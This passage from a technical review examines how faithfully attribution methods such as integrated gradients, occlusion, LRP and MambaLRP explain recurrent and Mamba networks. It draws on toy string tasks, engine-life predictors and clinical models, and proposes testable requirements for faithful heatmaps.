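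On 40 test engines, removing the 20 per cent of readings ranked most important moved the prediction by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients and 35.3 with occlusion. Restoring only those readings to an empty window brought the prediction within about 12 and 11 cycles of its original value, respectively. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing a random 20 per cent, so we can't tell how much of the 35-cycle change reflects good heatmaps. Attention, the one weak method in the paper's table, moved the prediction by 12.6 cycles in the deletion test, but that figure comes from a transformer rather than the LSTM.

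Occlusion did clearly better than IG on two harder data sets, in which engines run under six operating conditions. It moved the prediction by 60.8 and 51.6 cycles, compared with 41.5 and 35.1 for IG, though each result comes from one LSTM and only 20 engines. One possible cause is the use of zero, which represents the average reading. If the researchers standardised the readings across all six conditions together, that average may not be normal under any of them.

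Nguyen and colleagues also trained a second LSTM from a different random starting point and compared the two networks' heatmaps for the same engines. The rank correlation was 0.63 for IG and 0.56 for occlusion. Adding a little noise to one network's input readings hardly changed its heatmaps (the correlation was 0.98 for both methods), so unstable scoring is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the networks. The two LSTMs more likely rely on somewhat different readings, and an engineer who takes a heatmap as a description of the engine would get a different diagnosis from each.

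Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used hospital records to predict deaths, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They rated a heatmap higher if removing its high-scoring features lowered the predicted probability and removing its low-scoring features did not.

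IG, with 50 steps, beat random scores in all nine combinations of task and network, and beat DeepLIFT in eight. Only one method usually did better, and it needs an attention layer, so Fan and colleagues recommend IG for networks without attention despite the computation it requires. They didn't test LRP or occlusion. They tested input-times-gradient only indirectly, through GIM, a method designed for language models that practically reduces to input-times-gradient on a network without attention. GIM came first once on such networks.

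Not all of these networks solved their tasks. StageNet's accuracy for the diabetic complication was 99.5 per cent only because the complication is rare. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the positive cases, was 0.17. For length of stay, its accuracy was 58.6 per cent. A heatmap can be faithful to a poor network, but we can't tell from these results how well IG works on recurrent networks that get nearly everything right.

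### Why integrated gradients passes here and fails on hand-built networks

Deletion tests can reveal IG's failures. On Hao's finite-state network, deleting letters according to IG's scores was hardly better than deleting them at random. The difference in results is probably due mainly to the networks. An engine-life predictor has to give a graded answer, so its output, like that of the LSTMs that add and subtract, can't stay entirely flat as its inputs change. Its input is also only 30 steps long. A sum of 24 gradients could be accurate enough for such a network but useless for one whose output changes within a thousandth of the path. Neither applied study reports whether the scores added up to the change in output, although checking this takes almost no computation.

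A heatmap can also pass these tests with less accurate scores than a reader might assume. The tests use only the order of the scores, so scores that are several times too large don't affect the result if the order stays the same. When the top 20 per cent are removed together, mistakes in the order within that group don't affect it either.

A bias towards late inputs might even help, because engine wear builds up and the latest readings are probably the most informative about the remaining life. If so, a heatmap that was bright at the end only because gradients fade would still highlight useful readings. Neither study reports how the high scores were spread over time, so we can't rule this out.

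Deleting inputs by setting them to zero may also favour IG, because exact IG scores with a zero baseline add up to the total change in output from setting every input to zero. But a matching baseline doesn't guarantee success. When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour on the smaller VMamba, IG scored only 0.42 with that colour as its baseline, compared with 2.54 with a random-noise baseline and 0.01 for random attributions.

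### Do the scores add up?

Conservation tests use only the total of the scores, not their order. For LRP and input-times-gradient, this total should equal the output $F(x)$.

For input-times-gradient, the chain rule gives the total directly:

$$
\sum_{t,i}x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}(x)=\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha x)\right|_{\alpha=1}.
$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the output would change if all inputs grew in proportion. It equals $F(x)$ when doubling the inputs doubles the output, as it does in a network of ReLU units without biases. If the network has latched, making the inputs slightly larger barely changes the output, so the total is close to zero. If the output is a product of two quantities that both grow in proportion to the input, the total is twice the output. In networks with only ReLU and max pooling, input-times-gradient gives the same scores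 as the simplest form of LRP, according to Arras and colleagues, but in an LSTM it does not.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used conservation to find out where input-times-gradient goes wrong in Mamba, a recent family of recurrent networks. At its core is a state-space model:

$$
h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t .
$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input $x_t$. They act much like an LSTM's gates, with $A_t$ as the forget gate. Unlike those gates, they don't depend on the previous state, so an earlier input can change how a later one is stored only through another layer.

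Three parts of the network break conservation. In the table, $R$ is the score that arrives at the output of each part.

| Part | Computation | Total that reaches its input | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation | $y=x\,\sigma(x)$ | $R$ plus a term in $\sigma'(x)\,x^2$ | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as constant |
| State-space model | $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ depend on the input | $R$ plus the influence through $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ | Treat all three as constants |
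| Gate on its output | $y=z_A z_B$ | $2R$ | Treat half of the product as constant |

The errors can be large. A SiLU unit passes back 1.24 times the score it should at $x=2$, and a score with the wrong sign at $x=-2$. The gate's doubling compounds across layers, so ten gates in a row with nothing between them would multiply the total by 1,024 (own calculations).

The repair requires little new code. The software treats the listed quantities as constants, so gradients don't flow through them, and then computes input-times-gradient as usual in a single backward pass. The sum of the attributions then comes much closer to the output, and biases account for the remaining difference.

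To measure the gain, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues deleted inputs in order of their attribution scores, then in reverse order, and compared the average class score between the two runs. A larger difference indicates better attributions. The language models in this comparison were correct about nine times in ten.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, Vim-S |
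|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Input-times-gradient | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| IG, 30 steps | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| LRP without the repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Input-times-gradient scored below zero in 10 of 13 combinations of network and data, which means the inputs with low attributions mattered more than those with high attributions. Integrated gradients always scored above zero, and MambaLRP always scored highest.

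Nearly all of the gain comes from the repair to the state-space model. Without it, the result on images drops from 4.715 to 0.144. Without the repair to the gate, the result is still 4.022, and without the repair to SiLU it is 4.618. The damage in these networks therefore seems to come mostly from gradients that flow through the input-dependent parameters. The resulting heatmaps are noisy, while those of Hao's networks with saturated gates are blank.

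Treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, however, ignores one way that inputs affect the output. If a word matters only because it makes the network keep or discard another word, the method gives it no credit, as with the moneybag in the coin game. An average over thousands of deletions can improve even if the method misses every such case.

For the gate on the output, each factor instead gets half of the score. This split failed for the LSTMs that did arithmetic, because their forget gates took half of the remaining score at every time step. In Mamba, the gate on the output lies outside the recurrence, so the score for a stored value isn't halved again at each step, and both factors carry content from the input. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the gate none of the score, the result on images fell from 4.715 to 3.592.

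They also hid a passkey at eleven depths in long stretches of repeated text and asked a Mamba model to retrieve it. MambaLRP located the passkey accurately, but they don't report results for input-times-gradient on this test.

### Why a correct total is not enough

Kakati and Puhan repeated the conservation test on two VMamba networks. The sum of the input-times-gradient attributions typically differed from the output by 82 per cent of the output's value on one network and 86 per cent on the other. For MambaLRP the errors were 31 and 19 per cent, which they attribute partly to biases and normalisation layers that the original test networks lacked. Their own method, MambaLIFT, had an error of about one part in ten million. It explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference image, so constants such as biases cancel.

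They then showed that a correct total guarantees little about the heatmap. When they changed the rule MambaLIFT uses to pass scores back through the recurrent state, the total stayed correct, but the new heatmap's rank correlation with the original was only 0.54. They also deliberately put a wrong derivative in the code, and the conservation check didn't detect it.

Some methods make conservation automatic. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) treats an LSTM cell as a small layered network and rescales the shares at each layer so that they add up. Adjustable coefficients set the split between gates and signals, and we can't determine which values to choose by checking that the total is correct.

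According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), methods such as LRP describe how the output is shared among the inputs, not how it would change if we perturbed the inputs. Kakati and Puhan compared the two using noise images as the reference, and MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the difference in class score to the network's recurrent memory. But when they stopped the memory from carrying deviations from the reference between steps, the class score rose by 29 per cent of that difference.

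## What a faithful heatmap of a recurrent network would have to show

A heatmap's scores can add up correctly and do well in deletion tests without having a clear meaning. Before we can call the heatmap faithful, we have to decide what a score should measure. This choice matters a lot for the string aacb from Hao's pair task, where the answer is True because an a comes before the b, and the c plays no part.

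### Several correct heatmaps of one string

One option is a necessity score, which is 1 if deleting a letter changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The b scores 1 and the other letters score 0, since either a can replace the other. Hao instead expected every letter in a listed pair to get a nonzero score, including both a's.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit among the letters. We start with an empty string and add the letters one at a time, each in its proper place. The letter that completes a pair gets the credit, and we average over all orders. The c never completes a pair, so we need only the six orders of the other three letters. In four of them, we add at least one a before the b, so the b completes the pair. In the other two, we add the b first, and the next a completes the pair. The b therefore scores 2/3, each a scores 1/6 and the c scores 0.

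The three heatmaps measure different things, and each is correct for what it measures. Occlusion measures whether each letter is necessary, so its zeros for both a's are wrong only if we wanted to measure something else.

Some heatmaps are wrong by all three standards. One that marks only the b in acb is an example, because the a is necessary, belongs to the pair and has a Shapley value of 1/2. On aacb, the same kind of heatmap would pass as a necessity score, so a necessity test that used only that string would miss the fault.

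Shapley values also depend on how we define an absent letter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three usual definitions. We can replace absent inputs with a fixed reference, draw them at random independently of the remaining inputs, or average over the values that are likely given those inputs. The table compares deletion with a fixed reference (the zero vector) and with random letters drawn with equal probability from the four.

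| Treatment of absent letters | First a | Second a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Zero vector, counter network | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Zero vector, finite-state network | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random letter | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

(Own calculations, with an output of 1 for True and 0 for False.)

A zero vector erases the finite-state network's memory, so the answer is True only if the last three letters are all present, and those letters share the credit equally. When random letters replace the originals, a string of four contains a listed pair 73 per cent of the time, which leaves only 0.27 of the credit to divide. The letter "a" appears in only one of the listed pairs, while "c" appears in three, which helps explain why the irrelevant "c" scores higher than either "a". Every row contains exact Shapley values, but only the deletion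 scores match what most readers would expect "importance" to mean here.

### Requirements that we can test

We can break faithfulness down into six requirements. The tests use the pair task, where it's easy to tell whether a letter matters.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| An input that the network still uses keeps its credit, however early it came | Lengthen acb to acccccb. Deleting the a still changes the answer, so its score should not fade |
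| An input that changes nothing scores zero | Delete the c from aacb and from every shorter string made from its letters. The answer never changes, so the c should score zero |
| The scores depend on order | Compare aab with baa, which has the same letters but no listed pair |
| Redundant and joint inputs follow a stated rule | Say beforehand whether the two a's in aacb should score zero, share credit or both get full credit |
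| More accurate computation leaves the heatmap unchanged | Double the number of integration steps |
| The description names the baseline and the output | Ask someone else to reproduce the heatmap from the description alone |

The zero-score requirement is stricter than the usual axiom. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) requires a feature to score zero if it has no impact on the model's output. The third letter affects the answer in many other strings, so a method could highlight the c in aacb without breaking this axiom. The test in the table rules this out because it applies to a single string.

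A method can preserve order and still fail the memory test. LIMSSE, from Poerner and colleagues, fits a linear model to 3,000 sampled stretches of one to six consecutive words, which keeps the words in order. But if an a and a b are more than five positions apart, no sample contains both, so the linear model can't capture that they form a pair.

The last requirement includes other choices besides the reference input. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that may determine an attribution: how to treat absent inputs, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which perturbations to use and what quantity to conserve. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. The choice of output also matters, because a heatmap of a class score can differ from a heatmap of the class probability.

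### Function or mechanism

Hao's two networks for the pair task give the same answer on every valid string. Their heatmaps should match if the goal is to explain which answers the networks give, but not if it is to explain how the networks find them.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the assumption to other researchers and don't judge whether it is sound. Hao's networks are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions but one counts letters and the other rewrites a state at every step. A method that described both mechanisms perfectly would fail such a test.

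The c in acb has no effect on the answer, so a heatmap of the function should give it a score of zero. In the finite-state network, however, the value that records the a after the second step comes from the c, which is a good reason for a heatmap of the mechanism to give the c a nonzero score. A single score for the c therefore can't represent both the function and the mechanism.

Implementation invariance doesn't require the two networks to have the same heatmap, because it applies only to networks whose outputs match on all inputs, and theirs differ when letters are scaled to a fraction of their normal value. If every letter in acb has three quarters of its normal value, the finite-state network's score for True is 0.56 and the counter network's is 0.003 (own calculations). Both IG and saliency depend on inputs like these, which are not valid strings.

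We can explain the function without this problem by using only valid strings, where deletion scores based on the True or False answer are identical for the two networks. To explain the mechanism, we have to look at the hidden state. Gradient methods don't suit either purpose well, since their scores depend on more than the answers to valid strings but don't show what any hidden unit did.

### What completeness leaves open

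*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common attribution methods can't support the conclusions people draw from them. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including exact IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

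The question they consider is how the output would change if we moved one feature by up to some distance $\delta$. A user might want to know whether raising a sensor reading would raise the prediction, for example. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about the network. Specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any test based on the scores,

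$$
\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},
$$

which is no better than guessing without looking at the heatmap.

A network with one input shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the score at $F(1)-F(0)$. If this difference is 1, the score is 1 whether the output is rising, flat or falling near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the example to models with more features. Occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness, but with a zero baseline its score here is also $F(1)-F(0)$, so it has the same limitation.

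The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value, with some of the baseline outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as required near the input and have suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. An LSTM produces smooth functions and can only approximate such pieces, but the one-input example works equally well with smooth curves.

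The result applies more naturally to sensor readings and hospital records than to Hao's strings. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend the proof to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but each code in Hao's strings has only two, 0 or 1, marking whether a letter is present.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it also doesn't mean that most heatmaps are wrong. For a linear model, the usual methods give the right answer. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found that IG and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in most of their experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, though none of the networks was recurrent and the experiments used only 20 integration steps.

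For a recurrent network, the theorem helps distinguish between the effect of changing an input from zero to its actual value and the effect of changing it slightly. In the one-unit network that remembers the sign of its first input, IG gives that input 0.957, which correctly measures the first effect but doesn't show whether a small change would matter. The gradient is nearly zero, which correctly shows that a small change would have almost no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes. A blank saliency heatmap of a robust memory is therefore accurate about small changes, and is wrong only if read as showing what the network used.

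### The argument against flat scores

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that existing attribution methods can't faithfully explain a forecasting model's general behaviour. It calls an attribution flat if the score for each reading ignores the other readings through which it might act. Two of its examples use pairs of readings in which the second is always $\delta$ times the first, where $\delta$ is now a fixed number other than zero:

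$$
f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma\,(x_2-\delta x_1).
$$

The bracket is zero for all real data, so both models make the same forecasts. But the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 for $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta$ for $f_3$. In the paper's experiment, saliency, IG and two related methods all gave $x_1$ a score of 0 in $f_1$ and between 0.20 and 0.25 in $f_3$.

The paper sets two conditions for a good explanation. Models that make the same forecasts on all data that can occur must get the same scores, and an input must score zero if it adds no information about the forecast once we know all the other inputs. Gradient methods fail the first condition here. Whether they should meet it depends on the purpose of the explanation, because $f_3$ does use $x_1$. An engineer would want to know that a broken first sensor would make the forecast of $f_3$ wrong but not that of $f_1$.

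The problem of the two a's also arises under the second condition. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine each other, neither adds information once we know the other. Both must score zero, so the explanation is blank even though the forecast varies with the readings. The paper still counts the link from $x_2$ to the forecast as real, which conflicts with its own definition.

If the link between the readings is noisy, $x_1$ still helps to predict $x_2$, so a method that scores one reading at a time gives $x_1$ a nonzero score even in $f_1$, which does not use it. This score is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$. In a model with an extra term $\gamma x_1$, the score is proportional to $|\beta\delta+\gamma|$. If $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$, the two scores are equal, and no threshold can distinguish the models.

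This objection is sound for that kind of calculation, but it doesn't apply to every method the paper names. According to the paper's proof sketch, all versions of SHAP give $x_1$ a nonzero score in a model like $f_1$, but in its own experiment KernelSHAP, a common version, scored it 0.00.

The proposed remedy is an array with one entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time. With a single variable and a single forecast, as in the paper's worked examples, the array has as many entries as an ordinary heatmap, so the format alone can't solve the problem. The paper leaves open how to compute entries that meet both conditions. Two existing methods that replace missing readings with likely ones gave the correct zeros but missed a real effect of $x_1$. All the tested models were linear formulas with two readings, so the results are weak evidence of how often heatmaps of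 trained LSTMs mislead.

### Answering a narrow question

These limits matter less if we expect less of a heatmap. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a data set. A mean leaves out almost everything about the data, but it's useful because we know which question it answers. They argue that people designing explanation methods should also start with a specific question.

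In their view, most feature attributions fall short of this standard. The methods are all presented as showing which features are important, but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing. An occlusion score is clearer when described literally, as the drop in the class score when a zero vector replaces one token. This description is correct even for the finite-state network, where the zero vector erases the memory, although few people would want to know that number.

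A specific question about a feature can often be answered directly by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user can test whether a feature matters by running the model many times with different values, provided the output can't change too abruptly. For a group of ten features, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect at least 90 per cent of the effects of a given size, with no false alarms. In the pair task, the letters of aacb form only 16 subsets, so 16 runs show the effect of every possible deletion. Testing every deletion from a 20-letter string would take about a million runs, but deleting only one or two letters at a time would take 211, including one for the full string.

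Readers can misinterpret a heatmap even when it is clearly defined. Bordt and colleagues point out that even scientists frequently misinterpret p-values, which have long had an exact definition. A heatmap is probably easier to misread than a p-value, because its colours look like a general ranking of importance.

### Scores for groups of inputs

One row of scores can't show how inputs combine. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 both in a network that needs all three of its inputs and in one that needs any two of the three. A necessity score, which measures the effect of deleting one input, distinguishes the two networks but gives zero to every input of the second, even though that network needs two of them.

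We can describe pairs of inputs with a second set of scores. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is True and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the full string. For inputs $i$ and $j$, define

$$
I_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)-v(N\setminus j)+v(N\setminus\{i,j\}).
$$

In acb, the a and the b have a joint score of $1-0-0+0=1$ because the answer depends on both. In aacb, the two a's have a joint score of $1-1-1+0=-1$ because either can replace the other, a redundancy that the single scores don't show.

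Poerner and colleagues include groups in a simpler way. To score a word, they remove each run of $N$ consecutive words that contains it and average the drops in the output. On aacb with $N = 2$, counting runs that extend past the ends of the string, each a scores 1/2 and the b scores 1. The scores reflect that the a's matter together, but the c also scores 1/2 because one of its runs includes the b.

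### Following the hidden state

Another way to add information is to measure what the network stores at each step. In cell decomposition, the part of the current cell content that would reach the final score is

$$
n_t=w\cdot\Bigl(o_T\odot\tanh\bigl(f_{t+1}\odot\cdots\odot f_T\odot c_t\bigr)\Bigr).
$$

Here $w$ contains the output weights for the class, and the score of word $t$ is $n_t-n_{t-1}$. For aaabb in Hao's one-counter network, $n_t$ goes from 0.43 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.73 and back to 0.43 (own calculations). The sequence shows the count rising and falling, which an ordinary heatmap doesn't. But the differences are misleading as scores for individual letters, because the three a's get 0.43, 0.30 and 0.15 although each adds the same amount to the count.

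On aacb, this method assigns all the credit to the b in both of Hao's networks because it ignores influence that passes through the gates. A faithful heatmap therefore needs more than a record of the cell state over time.

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) measures how far a forecasting model's internal state moves as its window of past readings advances. Movement alone can't show relevance either. In Hao's finite-state network, the c in aacb moves the hidden state by 0.91, exactly as far as the b, while the second a doesn't move it at all (own calculations).

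Li and colleagues report that their scores identified influential readings better than IG on three of four data sets for the forecasting model MOMENT. But as printed, their formula adds up these distances, with fixed positive weights, over a growing stretch of the past. The total cannot decrease as the stretch grows, so the formula ranks the lags in the same order for every series. The good results could reflect where useful readings usually lie rather than which readings the model used for a particular forecast.

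### Interventions and extracted automata

We can find out what a stored value does by changing it and letting the network continue. Suppose we stop Hao's counter network after aac and reset its counter of a's to zero. When the b arrives, the gate stays shut and the score for True drops from 0.54 to 0. If we instead lower the counter from two a's to one, the score drops only to 0.53. Resetting the counter of c's has no effect (own calculations). These three results explain aacb better than any of the heatmaps above. They show that the b matters because the network has recorded at least one a, that a second a makes almost no difference, and that the c is irrelevant.

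Interventions are harder in trained networks, where the count of a's may be spread across many units. Setting a unit to zero may also produce a state that no real input would cause, much as a zero vector does. Copying the whole state from another string avoids this. If we replace the finite-state network's state after aac with its state after ac, nothing changes, because the two states are identical. If we use its state after c, the final b no longer completes a pair. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* cites research on causal abstraction, which tests whether an explanation and the network respond the same way to interventions.

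We could also summarise the whole network as an automaton by grouping together all hidden states that lead to the same answers whatever letters follow. For the pair task, we can label each state with the letters that would complete a pair. The path for aacb is then:

| Letters read | Letters that would complete a pair |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| a | b |
| aa | b |
| aac | b or d |
| aacb | pair complete |

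The second a changes nothing, and the c changes what could happen next but not what the b does. The automaton also shows that order matters, because each letter's effect depends on the current state.

An extracted automaton describes a network's function rather than its mechanism, since both of Hao's networks would produce the same automaton. A finite automaton is also not always sufficient. Deciding whether a string of any length has more a's than b's requires a count with no upper limit, so an automaton with a fixed number of states can match the network only on strings of limited length. A machine with counters would be more suitable. Hao cites a proof by Merrill that LSTMs with fully saturated weights can recognise only languages that such machines recognise. For networks that work with graded values, such as predictors of engine life, dividing the hidden states into a few groups would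 lose much of the detail.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find a case in which an explanation method fails, because an explanation simplifies the model and must leave something out. They therefore propose measuring how faithful a method is instead of only asking whether it is faithful. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, or for some inputs to a given model, even if it fails elsewhere.

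The evidence on recurrent networks supports both distinctions. In the deletion test, IG did well on one of Hao's networks for the pair task and badly on the other, and input-times-gradient works on the one-counter network only while the surplus of a's is small. But these results are hard to apply to a trained network because, as Hao points out, we usually don't know what kind of computation it has learned.

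We can test some of the six requirements without that knowledge. We can check the integration error for each heatmap, and we can insert neutral material after an important input to see whether the input's score fades faster than the effect of removing the input. An average over many inputs can hide a rare but systematic failure, such as LRP's failure to credit the moneybag in the coin game. If only one decision in a hundred depended on such a gate, a method could fail in all of those cases and still get an average grade of 99 per cent.
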